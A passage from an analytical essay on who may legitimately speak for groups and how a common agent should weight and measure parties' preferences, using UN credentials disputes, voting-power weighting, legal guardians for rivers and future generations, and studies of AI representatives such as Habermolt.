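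Many effective spokesmen have appointed themselves. Martin Luther King spoke for many African Americans who had never voted for him or belonged to his congregation, and a strict requirement that spokesmen be elected would have excluded him. In 2000 *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?" of the charities and activists then lobbying world leaders, and considered the answer damning. Montanaro treats the question as a real problem in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, as she had in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012). She compares the claimed constituency, the people a spokesman claims to represent, with the authorising constituency, the people who can approve him and hold him to account.

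The musician Bono claimed to speak for Africans about debt, trade and AIDS. His authorising constituency was the membership of ONE, an organisation he co-founded, which reported more than 7 million members in 2016. If few of those members are the Africans he speaks for, he answers to sympathisers, who may care more about how a campaign makes them feel than about what it does. He could still help the people he speaks for, and Montanaro mentions the G8's promise to double its funding for African countries. She would weigh such effects, on the claimed constituency and on others, but she doesn't think good results make the relationship democratic. This position is reasonable, but the convener would have to make a judgement at the start of the talks, before anyone knows the results.

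Bodies that consult such groups don't always make that judgement. Montanaro cites a finding that the European Commission does not ask organisations to demonstrate their credentials for representing the people whose interests they advocate. A convener who wants to do better could run these checks:

1. Write down exactly whom the man claims to speak for, and about what. "The village" might mean only the boat owners. A mandate to discuss fishing rights does not cover an agreement to move the village.
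2. Ask how he got the role and who can take it away from him, and talk to some of the people who chose him.
3. Compare the people who chose him, pay him and can dismiss him with the people he says he represents. If a cannery in the city pays him, he speaks for the cannery until the villagers confirm otherwise.
4. Show the villagers both his claim and his account of what they want, and leave time for objections and rival spokesmen.
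5. Put the question privately to a random sample. If 70 out of 100 accept him, the true share is probably between 61% and 79%. A petition with 700 signatures shows that 700 people signed it, and leaves open what the rest think.
6. Set a date on which his mandate ends, and a way for the villagers to recall him before then.

If the sampled villagers split 55 to 45, the village may need two spokesmen. The two should share the village's weight, because giving each the full weight would double the village's influence. The checks are easier for some parties to pass than for others. A town has minutes and a register of voters, while people living under an army that bans meetings have neither. A convener who insists on such records would let the army decide who speaks for those people.

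### How the UN handles rival delegations

The United Nations faces this problem when two governments claim one country's seat. Each delegation must submit credentials signed by a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister, but a signature can't resolve a dispute over who holds those offices. A Credentials Committee of nine member states examines the credentials and reports to the General Assembly, which decides. In 1950 the Assembly resolved that it should consider such disputes in light of the purposes and principles of the UN Charter and the circumstances of each case. The committee can therefore weigh control of the country, an election or other factors.

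The committee faced two disputes in 2021. In February, Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. The ambassador she had appointed, Kyaw Moe Tun, opposed the coup and asked to stay, while the junta nominated a military veteran, Aung Thurein. In August, the Taliban took Afghanistan and nominated Suhail Shaheen to replace Ghulam Isaczai, the ambassador of the government they had ousted. The committee deferred both decisions, as TRT World's *Afghanistan, Myanmar won't be let into UN for now* recounts, and both sitting ambassadors kept their places. When the Taliban ruled from 1996 to 2001, the committee also deferred its decision each time, which left the ousted government's envoy in the seat.

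The committee deferred on Myanmar again the following year. TRT World's *UN again blocks Myanmar military from taking UN seat* quotes a campaigner who complained of "glaring inconsistencies", because Kyaw Moe Tun sat in the General Assembly while the same rival claims had left Myanmar's seat at the UN Human Rights Council empty.

By 2026 the army had held an election, which its opponents called a sham. Its government told the UN in September that Kyaw Moe Tun was occupying the office illegitimately, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026). On the other side, Khin Ohmar's *U Kyaw Moe Tun must remain Myanmar’s Permanent Representative* (2026) cited petitions and an open letter from 191 civil society organisations. It listed the members of that year's Credentials Committee as the Bahamas, Belgium, Benin, China, Jamaica, Russia,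 Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. China and Russia back the military's government (Radio Free Asia, 2026).

Kyaw Moe Tun still kept the seat, as the Burmese news organisation DVB reported on 3 December in *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026). DVB's Burmese-language coverage said the committee had confirmed him unanimously and without a vote, in a document dated 18 November. It is unclear whether the committee accepted his papers or put off the choice again. He keeps his seat either way, but only acceptance would be a judgement that his claim is better than his rival's.

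His supporters base that claim on the 2020 general election. Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), which carries a statement by the 191 organisations, also cites a ruling of 19 November 2026 in which the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, through its military's operations. An army that does this to part of a population is a poor candidate to speak for that population. But the election supports his claim less strongly than it once did, because Myanmar elects parliaments for five years and the 2020 mandate would have expired by now. The army has little standing to object on that ground, since it prevented the parliament from sitting. The election was also flawed from the start, because the authorities of the time had barred most Rohingya from voting.

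Afghanistan is a more extreme case. Diplomats from a republic that collapsed in 2021 still hold its seat, and the committee has repeatedly postponed its decision. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* reports that the head of their mission, Nasir Ahmad Faiq, did not give the country's scheduled speech in September 2026 because he was attending another event. In June, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News reported that the General Assembly had elected Afghanistan one of the vice-presidents of its 2026 session. The Afghan people have almost no means of instructing or removing whoever fills the seat or the vice-presidency.

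| Ground for the claim | Myanmar | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| Control of territory | Favours the army in the capital and main cities, but armed opponents hold other areas | Favours the Taliban |
| Last competitive national election | Favours Kyaw Moe Tun (2020) | Favours the former republic (2019, with fewer than two million votes) |
| Deferral | Keeps the sitting ambassador | Keeps the sitting diplomats |
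| Acceptance by the population | Petitions and open letters support Kyaw Moe Tun | No safe way to ask |

Seating whoever controls the territory makes some sense, because an agreement about vaccines or refugees needs a signature from people who can carry it out. But giving the seat to whoever holds the capital also rewards coups, and military power is not evidence of what the population wants. An election is much better evidence, although it becomes less reliable over time and may have left people out. Deferring the decision, which keeps the sitting envoy in place, denies the usurper the seat and avoids a fight inside the committee, but it favours whoever was there before, good or bad. In 1979 Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge, who had killed well over a million Cambodians, and the Assembly went on seating their envoys for years. The Assembly accepted their credentials rather than deferring,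 but a rule of always keeping the sitting envoy would have had the same result.

A convener can adopt this caution without letting the question drift. Before any dispute arises, she could announce that a sitting spokesman will stay for one year while she investigates, and that she will then check again whether the population accepts him. She could also separate the tasks that the UN combines in one seat. The Taliban may be the right people to ask whether an aid convoy can pass, but that does not mean an agent should rely on them to learn what Afghan women prefer.

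### One share, one head or a square root

The committee does not have to count Myanmar's 55 million people, because each state has one vote in the General Assembly regardless of its size. A common agent that adds utilities, however, needs a weight for each party. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities but does not by itself determine what the weights should be.

Giving each party one share suits parties that must consent as equals. States argue for it because each is sovereign, and co-founders of a firm might want it too. It also keeps a large group from outweighing its small neighbours. But because the village has a sixth of the town's population, equal shares make each villager count six times as much as each townsperson. Weighting each party by its population removes that inequality, and is the natural choice for anyone who thinks that the people matter and the parties are only a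 convenient way to group them.

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed something in between for votes in a world assembly. *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946) gives each nation's delegate a weight proportional to the square root of its electorate. The reasoning begins with one voter's chance of deciding an election at home. Suppose that everyone tosses a coin between yes and no. Among three voters, your vote decides the result if the other two disagree, which happens half the time. Among five, the other four must split two against two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, or 3/8. For a large electorate of n people, the chance of a tie among the others is close to

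√(2/(πn)).

A voter's chance of deciding the vote is about 1 in 40 in the village of 1,000 people and 1 in 97 in the town of 6,000. The town has six times as many people, but a voter's chance there is smaller by a factor of only √6, or about 2.4. A voter's influence on the assembly is their chance of deciding the vote at home times their delegate's chance of deciding the vote in the assembly. To give all voters equal influence, each delegate's chance must be proportional to the square root of the population they represent.

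However, a delegate's power can differ from its weight. The square-root weights for the town, farm district and village are about 77, 55 and 32. In a simple majority vote, any two of these beat the third, so the three delegates have equal power. If weights are proportional to population, the town outvotes the other two together and has all the power. In an assembly with many members and a suitable threshold, power follows weight much more closely. An agent that adds utilities doesn't have this problem, because every extra unit of weight changes the total.

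The square-root rule also depends heavily on the assumption that people vote like independent coin tosses. Under that assumption, the winning side leads by about 62 people on average in a town of 6,000, and by about 25 in a village of 1,000. A delegate who reports "the town wants the dam" then typically speaks for only about 62 more people than oppose it, and square-root weights account for this. But villagers who all live off the same fish won't vote like coin tosses. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi compared the model with real elections and found that large electorates don't produce the near-ties it predicts. When people in a place share interests, the lead grows roughly in proportion to the population, which favours weighting by population.

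A neater remedy for a common agent is to weight each party by its number of members. This works if each party's utilities are averaged over all its members, including those who disagree, because the averages then already reflect the party's divisions. Square-root weighting is mainly useful when delegates report only the majority's view and nobody can find out what the other members think.

The European Union's Council, where ministers of the 27 member states vote on laws, combines two of these rules by counting states equally in one test and by population in another. Most proposals pass if 55% of the states (15) vote in favour and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Weighting votes by population alone would give Germany roughly 150 times the weight of Malta, and weighting them by the square root of population would give it about 12 times. The treaty also requires at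 least four states to block a proposal. Otherwise Germany, France and Italy, with nearly half the population, could block any law by themselves.

This rule decides whether to change the status quo, which is a different job from ranking outcomes. In the river example, it would require two of the three parties and 6,500 of the 10,000 people. The town and the farm district both prefer either project to an untouched river, so a proposal for the dam would pass, and so would one for the canal. Once either had passed, however, a motion to replace it with the other would fail. The town alone lacks a second party, while the farms and the village together have only 4,000 people. The result therefore depends on which proposal comes up first. A common agent with a single utility function has to score all three options at once, so it needs weights:

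| Weight | Dam | Canal | River left alone | Winner if the village has only 550 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share per party | 1.3 | **2.1** | 1 | Canal |
| Square root of population | 93.9 | **117.1** | 31.6 | Canal |
| By head | 6,900 | **7,100** | 1,000 | Dam |

All three rules choose the canal if the village has 1,000 people. Counting by head is the only rule that would choose the dam if the village had fewer than 600, so an unchecked claim of 1,000 can decide the result only under that rule. Sending all the census-takers to the village would still be a mistake, because errors in the other counts matter too. With the other figures fixed, the dam would also win if the town had more than 6,500 people, or if the farm district had fewer than about 2,715. The village's figure would have to be wrong by 40% to change the result, the farm district's by less than 10% and the town's by little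 more than 8%. The convener should therefore check the two larger parties' numbers most closely, even though those parties are respectable and keep proper registers.

Each rule has a respectable defence, so whoever chooses between them can steer the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that designers could list the ethically defensible options, work out which one gives the result they personally want, and pick that. Nobody could catch them by examining the rule. A convener who settles the weights before she sees anyone's numbers has less room to steer the result, though she can usually guess that a large town will want the dam.

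### Splitting, merging and inflating

Suppose the town reorganises itself as four boroughs, each with its own seat and the same preferences. With one share per party, the dam now scores 4.3 and the canal 3.9, although the residents are the same. Stalin's diplomats used this method when the UN began, asking for a seat for every Soviet republic. They got extra seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia, so Moscow could count on three votes in the Assembly. Baum notes that American political parties took positions on statehood for Alaska and Hawaii that suited their own interests, as they now do for the District of Columbia. Each new state gets two senators, regardless of its population.

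Weighting each party by its population removes the reward for splitting, since four boroughs of 1,500 people still add up to 6,000. But it also gives each party a reason to overstate its population. In Nigeria in the early 1960s, each region's seats in parliament were to depend on the census. The government scrapped the first count amid accusations of inflated figures, and many people distrusted the second as well.

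The two problems are linked. All three rules give a party of n people a weight of nᵃ, where a is 0 for one share per party, 1/2 for the square root and 1 for weights by head. Splitting into k equal parts multiplies the party's total weight by k¹⁻ᵃ, and claiming k times as many people multiplies it by kᵃ. With k = 4, the gains are:

| What the party does | One share per party | Square root | By head |
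|---|---|---|---|
| Splits into four equal parties | ×4 | ×2 | ×1 |
| Claims four times its population | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 |
| Creates three more parties of its own size | ×4 | ×4 | ×4 |

A weighting rule that gives less reward for inflating a headcount gives more for splitting one community into several on paper, and square-root weights leave some reward for both. The convener should therefore pick the rule whose abuse she can detect. If there is a reliable census, weighting by headcount is safer. If she can't count people but can tell real communities from those that exist only on paper, perhaps because the real ones have separate histories and budgets, equal shares may do less harm.

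Merging is advantageous in other circumstances. Suppose the town and the farm district form a union of 9,000 people, vote inside it, and send one delegate with the majority's preferences. The town has the majority, so the delegate reports 1 for the dam and 0.6 for the canal. When reports are weighted by headcount, the dam wins by 9,000 to 5,900. The farmers are thus counted in favor of a project they like much less than the canal. Averaging the preferences of all 9,000 members would have prevented this, which is another reason to check the individual preferences behind a delegate's single answer.

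Counting a population does the most harm when it strengthens someone who acts against the people counted. Under the United States Constitution of 1787, three fifths of each state's enslaved people counted towards its seats in the House of Representatives, although enslaved people could not vote. Slaveholding states had wanted to count them in full. In Montanaro's terms, enslaved people were part of the claimed constituency but not the authorising constituency. They would have been better off not being counted at all, because every extra seat went to politicians whom slaveholders had helped to elect. So a convener should establish whether a population accepts a spokesman before she gives him more weight for its size.

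### Making new members and removing old ones

The last row of the table shows why new members are harder to handle than false members. A party that actually creates three more of its own size gains fourfold under every rule, and a census would only confirm the gain. Human groups can do this slowly. Baum describes governments that have encouraged births to preserve one group's majority, and governments that have forcibly sterilised members of another group.

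Copying AI systems would be far quicker. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), observe that digital minds could multiply as quickly as the hardware to run them, whereas norms that give every individual an equal share of income or votes rely on slow population growth. Baum adds that copies share their weaknesses, so one attack could change the values of a whole population. An attacker could therefore corrupt someone else's copies without making any.

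A convener could give each original mind one share and have its copies divide it, so that copying adds no weight. The same rule works for a person who sends five AI agents to the talks, if the weight belongs to the person. But if a thousand copies can each suffer, each has as much to lose as the original had, and a thousandth of a share looks like punishment for how they were created. If the copies can't suffer and have no other claim, they shouldn't have a share at all. Dividing the share is best seen as a safeguard while nobody knows which of these is true.

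Another remedy is to close the list of members on a date before anyone hears that an agent is coming. Minds created later to sway the sum would then carry no weight. This would also help against the most violent manipulation that Baum considers, in which one country invests in AI and another in weapons. The first country builds an advanced system that follows the values of everybody currently alive. The second then kills the first country's people, and the system adopts the values of those who remain. A list closed beforehand would keep the dead in the sum, with whatever preferences they had recorded, so the killers would gain less, although they could still seize the computers.

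Baum shows that the aggregation rule may not prohibit such an attack. If standing belongs to all living adults, the dead no longer have it, and the sum over the survivors is still correct. The objection has to come from the law or from a moral principle outside the sum. He is right, so a convener needs a rule against manipulation that the parties cannot change by changing their numbers.

A closing date cannot be set very far in the past, however. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on future generations and on nonhumans, and that their values would weigh much more in any count taken today if not for genocide. When the EU renegotiated its voting rules in 2007, Poland's prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, wanted square-root weights and similarly argued that Poland would have had 66 million people instead of 38 million without the Second World War. Other governments did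 not take up the idea of counting the missing people. There is no obvious way to poll people who were never born, and almost every nation could claim losses of its own. A smaller correction is possible, such as a minimum share for a group that past violence has reduced, but its size would be a moral judgement, which a census could not settle.

The closing date also disadvantages the village. A child born there the following year would have no weight in a decision about the river she will live beside, and neither would her children.

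## Representing parties who have no negotiator

Some parties to the river talks cannot send a negotiator, such as the fish or a child who will be born in the village next year. The adult villagers could send one, but suppose nobody who would pass the convener's checks has come forward. The convener can leave such parties to the goodwill of those who do attend. Alternatively, she can appoint a guardian, question a random sample of members, predict what the members want, or give each member an AI representative, which is an AI system that negotiates or votes for one principal.

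If the common agent adds utilities by head, each of the last four methods has to produce a rating for every option. Two of the village's ratings are easy, since people who live off fish will like the untouched river best and the dam least. Only the canal is in doubt, so call its rating c. Without the village, the dam has 6,900 points and the canal 6,600. The village adds 1,000 × c to the canal and nothing to the dam, so the canal wins if

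6,600 + 1,000c > 6,900,

which means that c must be above 0.3. A guardian who values the canal at 0.5 for the villagers secures it, by 7,100 to 6,900. A guardian who values it at 0.25 gives the town its dam, by 6,900 to 6,850. Both could be honest, and they might differ only over how many families could go on fishing beside a canal.

Relying on goodwill means leaving out the village's number and hoping that the townspeople care enough about the villagers to rate the canal higher themselves. This takes no money or institution, which may be why livestock and future people mostly have only goodwill to rely on. But goodwill tends to run out when it requires a large sacrifice, and a town that badly needs power will find it hard to care about fish.

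### Guardians for a river and for future generations

A guardian speaks for a party that did not choose her. Parents do this for small children, and courts appoint guardians for adults who can no longer decide for themselves. A New Zealand law has extended the idea to a river, and a Welsh law has extended it to people not yet born.

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settles historical claims by Whanganui River Māori against the Crown. It makes the river, including its tributaries and bed, a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. A two-person office, Te Pou Tupua, acts in its name. The iwi (tribes) with interests in the river nominate one person, and the environment minister nominates the other for the Crown. Each side must invite the other's comments on its proposed nominee before they jointly appoint the pair.

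The guardians run a fund, look after the parts of the riverbed that the Crown used to own, and may take part in official proceedings that affect the river. They must act in the river's interests and set up ways to consult the iwi and report to them. Officials who make decisions about the river under certain laws must "recognise and provide for" its status and values. Under other laws they need only "have particular regard to" them. In either case, their written decisions must explain how they did so.

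The officials still keep their discretion, and the Act generally leaves private property and rights to water and fish unchanged. If someone proposed a dam on the Whanganui, the guardians could object and the officials would have to consider the river's status. The guardians would have no general veto, although owning the bed might give the river some leverage over anything built on it.

The appointments seem to have worked as Parliament intended. The first guardians were Tariana Turia, a former member of parliament, and Turama Hawira, an educator. They took three-year terms and managed a $30 million fund, according to Waatea News' *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (2017). When Turia stepped down, the minister and an iwi trust named Keria Ponga to join Hawira, as RNZ reported in *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River*. It is harder to tell whether the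 guardians have left the river better off, because they arrived together with the money and the settlement, and there is no comparable case without guardians.

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* created a Future Generations Commissioner, whom the Welsh Ministers choose after consulting a committee of the Welsh legislature. As passed, the Act makes the Commissioner a guardian of "the ability of future generations to meet their needs". Under that wording, the Commissioner does not have to guess what people in 2100 will prefer, since they will need clean water whatever their tastes.

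The Commissioner can advise public bodies, review their conduct and require information from them. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation made after a review, unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or decides on another course. It must publish its response, including its reasons if it refuses.

The appointment is a weaker point. Senedd Research's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* lists the Welsh Ministers among the public bodies that the Act covers, so ministers choose the person who reviews them. People who will be alive in 2100 can't object if the ministers choose someone timid. The Whanganui arrangement is better because the iwi, who are one of the nominators, have a long connection with the river and would notice a timid guardian. But the iwi also have interests of their own, which could differ from the river's, if a river has any.

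A well-known test of the Welsh system was a proposed M4 relief road around Newport, which Sophie Howe, then the Commissioner, opposed. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it against the advice of the inspector who had run the public inquiry, citing the cost and the damage to the environment. Howe's objections may have helped, but the road would have cost well over a billion pounds, which might have stopped it anyway.

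Neither law requires a guardian to give a number, but a common agent needs one, so it matters a great deal who appoints the guardian. If the town alone chose the village's guardian, it could look for an honest person who believes that fishing has no future and sets c at 0.25. Borrowing from the Whanganui arrangement, the convener could let some villagers name one guardian and the town another, then average their values for c. If one guardian chose 0.5 and the other 0.25, c would be 0.375 and the canal would win by 6,975 to 6,900.

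### Asking some people and predicting the rest

Unlike the fish, the villagers can answer questions, so an interviewer can survey a sample of them even if they have no leader. The sample can be small. Suppose the villagers are as divided as possible, with half rating the canal at 0 and half at 1, so that c is 0.5. A random sample of 25 would give an estimate of c below 0.3 only about 2% of the time. The greater danger is that some people are harder to reach than others. If the interviewer calls while the boats are out, she will mostly meet people who don't fish, and visiting more houses at that hour won't correct the bias.

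The people in a sample can also discuss the question before answering it. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, describe a proposal by Luigi Zingales, Oliver Hart and Hélène Landemore for assemblies of about 150 randomly chosen investors. Members would debate the ethical trade-offs that companies face and write guidelines for the managers who vote on everyone's behalf. They would have time to learn and hear other views, and few investors do either at home. But people who accept the invitation may differ from those who decline, and guidelines can miss what a particular investor cares about.

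Language models can be used to estimate everyone's answers, including those of people who were never asked the question. The best-known test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and had the model answer a long social survey as that person would. Its answers matched the person's own about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model predicted their answers about 85% as well as they reproduced them.

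A larger set of tests found a weaker match. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "twins" of members of an American survey panel from their earlier answers, and ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

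These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the tests measure different things. If 90 out of 100 villagers oppose the dam, a model that answers "oppose" for everybody is right 90% of the time without using any information about individuals. A correlation measures how well a model tells people apart, which is harder than matching their answers. The tests also used different questions, and Park's agents had long interviews to draw on.

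People often recognise their own views in what a model writes for them. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, cite an experiment in which a language model produced statements about abortion policy, and 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali suspect that people would be more discriminating if more were at stake. That seems right, since it is easy to approve a statement that will never become law.

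An agent that adds utilities needs only the village's average, so it can tolerate mistakes about individuals if they cancel out. Mistakes in the same direction are far more harmful. For example, each villager might have an AI representative, and some representatives might know too little about their villager and answer as the average person elsewhere on the river would. That person rates the dam at about 0.77, the canal at 0.73 and the untouched river at 0. Each such answer reduces the canal's lead of 200 points by a little over half a point. If more than 375 of the 1,000 representatives answer this way, the agent chooses the dam, which no villager wants.

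### Habermolt

Some evidence of this kind of convergence comes from a public website where AI agents take part in debates for their users. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the site, which launched before anyone had settled how such representatives should work. It had 159 agents and had held 140 debates when the paper was written.

An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open debates and joins those where its notes seem sufficient. It writes a short opinion in the user's name. It can see everyone else's opinions and may propose a statement that the whole group could accept. Each agent then ranks all the proposed statements. If a user sends their agent to a particular debate, it first interviews them about the topic.

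The platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. If one statement beats each of the others by a majority of agents, it wins. Sometimes there is no such statement, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then uses chains of victories, where a chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. The winner is the statement whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back to it.

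This uses only the order of each ranking, which could change the outcome on the river even if every agent were perfectly faithful. The town's 6,000 agents would rank the dam above the canal, and the other 4,000 would do the reverse. The dam also beats the untouched river by 9,000 to 1,000, so it wins. The canal wins when the common agent adds utilities, because the farmers and villagers care more about the difference between dam and canal than the townspeople do, and rankings don't record the strength of a preference.

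Low and colleagues measured how similar opinions in the same debate were to one another, with 1 as the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes opened with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and opinions were just as similar when users ran agents on their own software.

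This suggests that the language model's own tendencies fill the gaps in an agent's information, though the evidence is limited. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may already have more unusual views. Varied opinions can also be wrong, so Low and colleagues treat variety as an imperfect sign of faithfulness.

An interviewer can also sway a person's views through the choice of questions. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026), Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards the ban after answering questions about children's mental health, but against it after answering questions about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

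Low and colleagues tested the quality of the winning statements by comparing ten ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten debates. Two language models judged the results. Both rated Habermolt's method the most representative, but gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being concrete enough to act on. Asking a single model to read all the opinions and write something specific produced statements that scored 3.9 and 2.9.

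The two judges disagreed widely on whether the specific statements still represented people. Both compared them with statements from a plainer prompt, from each agent's point of view. One preferred the specific statements in 26% of its clear verdicts and the other in 87%. Given this disagreement, and because neither judge was a user, the claim that specific statements represent people less well needs better evidence.

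The most important finding is that of the 91 people whose Habermolt agent had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one, even though users can edit their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time. The platform recalculates the winner after an edit, and each week it emails users about the agent's action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Some of the people who never revised an opinion may have been satisfied, but the debates are not binding, so users had little reason to check. Low and Duys conclude that getting people to return is at least as hard as representing them well.

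Even a user who returns may not fix much. Correcting the agent's notes changes what it writes in future, but the user still has to find and edit each opinion it has already written, which means fifty corrections if the agent has joined fifty debates based on a misunderstanding.

### Votes for people who own funds

Millions of people own company shares through mutual funds, and the fund managers usually cast the votes for those shares. Some managers now let investors choose from a short list of voting policies, but in a trial at Vanguard, one of the largest managers, only 2% of eligible investors did so. Fulay and colleagues propose giving every investor an AI representative that learns their views from questions and interviews and then votes on each proposal.

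The model estimates the probability πᵢ that investor i would support a proposal. The fund multiplies this by vᵢ, the investor's share of the money in the fund, and adds the results:

v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ.

It can then split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding, which can reverse the outcome. Suppose three investors own 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and the model puts their chances of supporting a proposal at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The weighted sum is 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.54, so the fund votes yes. With rounding, the largest investor counts as a no and the other two as yes, so support falls to 40% and the fund votes no.

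Investors would receive each decision with an explanation, and could correct the representative or give it more information. Fulay and colleagues also hope that the representative could eventually vote as the investor would after proper study, an idea they take from Yudkowsky's work on extrapolated volition. That would make errors much harder to find, because an investor who disliked a vote and said the model got her wrong could be told that she would agree if she knew more.

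The scheme is still a proposal, though parts of it would be easy to test by comparing predictions with votes that investors have cast. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that models may predict some groups better than others, that many representatives could make the same mistake at once, and that investors might stop paying attention altogether. The last risk is much smaller at Vanguard, where participation is already only 2%, than it would be in a national election.

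### Predicting a vote and holding a mandate

A mandate is permission to act for someone, usually with limits and a way to withdraw it. Correctly predicting what a person wants does not give you a mandate. Your sister may know which house you would buy, but she can't sign the contract without your permission. Low and Duys acknowledge that this applies to their own platform, and say that agents will need new technical and social arrangements before they can act responsibly for people.

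Lazar and Manuali think that replacing voting with AI representatives, even accurate ones, would lose much of what makes voting worthwhile. People who lose a vote can see how the count went, which gives them a reason to accept the result, but it is hard to see why they should accept a defeat decided by machines. Citizens who leave politics to a machine also get no practice at it. And a model that predicts their views from last year's answers gives them no chance to change their minds after meeting someone who disagrees.

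These objections are strong when AI representatives replace people who would otherwise have taken part, and weaker when nobody would have consulted those people anyway. Low and Duys say they want to address decisions that people are left out of because convening them costs too much, and the village is such a case. However, a convener who can easily get a prediction of what the villagers want may decide that she no longer needs to hear from them, so the prediction could become the reason they are absent.

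If the representative only supplies the village's ratings, it mainly needs to be accurate. We can count a toddler's asthma without her permission, for example. But if the representative accepts money for the fishing rights or agrees to move the village, it binds the villagers to a promise they never made, and an accurate guess that they would have made it is not enough. A prediction can therefore be enough to include a party, but making concessions for that party requires a mandate. People born in 2100 can't give one, so their guardian should be able to report their needs and object on their behalf, but should have no power to sell what they will depend on.

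People who can answer could at least confirm what an AI is about to submit for them. *Supercooperation* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on a workshop in Seoul, describes how Team Mirai, a Japanese party that won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, collects citizens' problems through a chatbot. The party receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. On Habermolt, an agent can submit an opinion first and leave the user to object later. Because so few users return, asking for confirmation first looks safer, but it excludes everyone who doesn't reply, and they may be the people the system was supposed to reach.

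### When some parties have better AIs

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) imagines an AI delegate for every citizen, which would read each bill and vote as its owner would. Lavi worries most that powerful people would have to build such a system and then step aside, which they seldom do. If the delegates also argue and bargain, citizens would be represented unequally even with one delegate each, because some delegates will be better at it than others.

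Kulveit points out in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that companies and states will have AI representatives too. Rich organisations already hire better lawyers. But people still do a company's thinking, so a person who takes it to court faces other people and may outwit them. If both sides use AI, someone with a cheap model faces a company that can pay for a stronger one and let it think for longer. The company's AIs can also work towards a single goal, while a thousand citizens' AIs each pursue a different one.

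Kulveit offers this as an argument and calls for experiments, and one early result supports part of it. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models haggle over consumer goods and found that users' results differed significantly depending on which model bargained for them. Negotiating over a river is very different from haggling over a phone, but ability probably still matters when the stakes are higher.

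The best reply comes from *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* by Krier, who works on policy at the AI company Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He would have governments or charities pay for a basic agent for those who can't afford one, much as they pay for public defenders, and he expects the cost to fall quickly. He notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Agents could also organise people who are now too scattered to resist. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost at once and name a single price. Everyone would have an equal vote on questions about a community's values, whatever their wealth.

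A basic agent is like a public defender. It guarantees a minimum, but rich defendants still hire better lawyers, and in bargaining it matters how good the other side's agent is. The point about coalitions is more convincing, especially for a group like the village, whose members all want the same thing. But the village's bargaining position still depends on who holds the rights when the talks begin, which Krier concedes is a political choice that agents cannot make for us. If the villagers own the fishing rights, the town has to buy them out. If they don't, they have to pay the town not to build, and they have little money to do so.

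Kulveit agrees that personal AIs would help somewhat, but thinks that people also need a state that is on their side. Such a state can provide equal votes, among other things. Adding utilities by head has a similar effect, because a skilled negotiator cannot make 6,000 townspeople count as 7,000. But a better AI could still influence the numbers that go into the sum. The town's AI would only have to persuade the convener that the villagers' rating of the canal is 0.29.

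## Measuring preferences and putting them on a common scale

The town's rating of the canal matters as much as the village's. If the agent counts by head and the other figures don't change, the town must rate the canal above about 0.57 for it to win, and the town's rating in the table is 0.6. The margin is narrow, so the convener needs to know where the 0.6 comes from and how reliable it is.

### Finding a number with gambles

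The convener varies the odds of a gamble, as with the traveller's trip to Bangkok. She offers the townspeople a choice between the canal for certain and a gamble that ends in the dam with probability p and otherwise leaves the river alone. Their rating of the canal is the value of p at which they have no preference between the two. If they choose the canal when p is 0.5 and the gamble when p is 0.75, the rating lies between those values. She tries 0.62, where they take the gamble, then 0.58, where they take the canal, and soon arrives at 0.6. She finds the farmers' and villagers' middle ratings in the same way.

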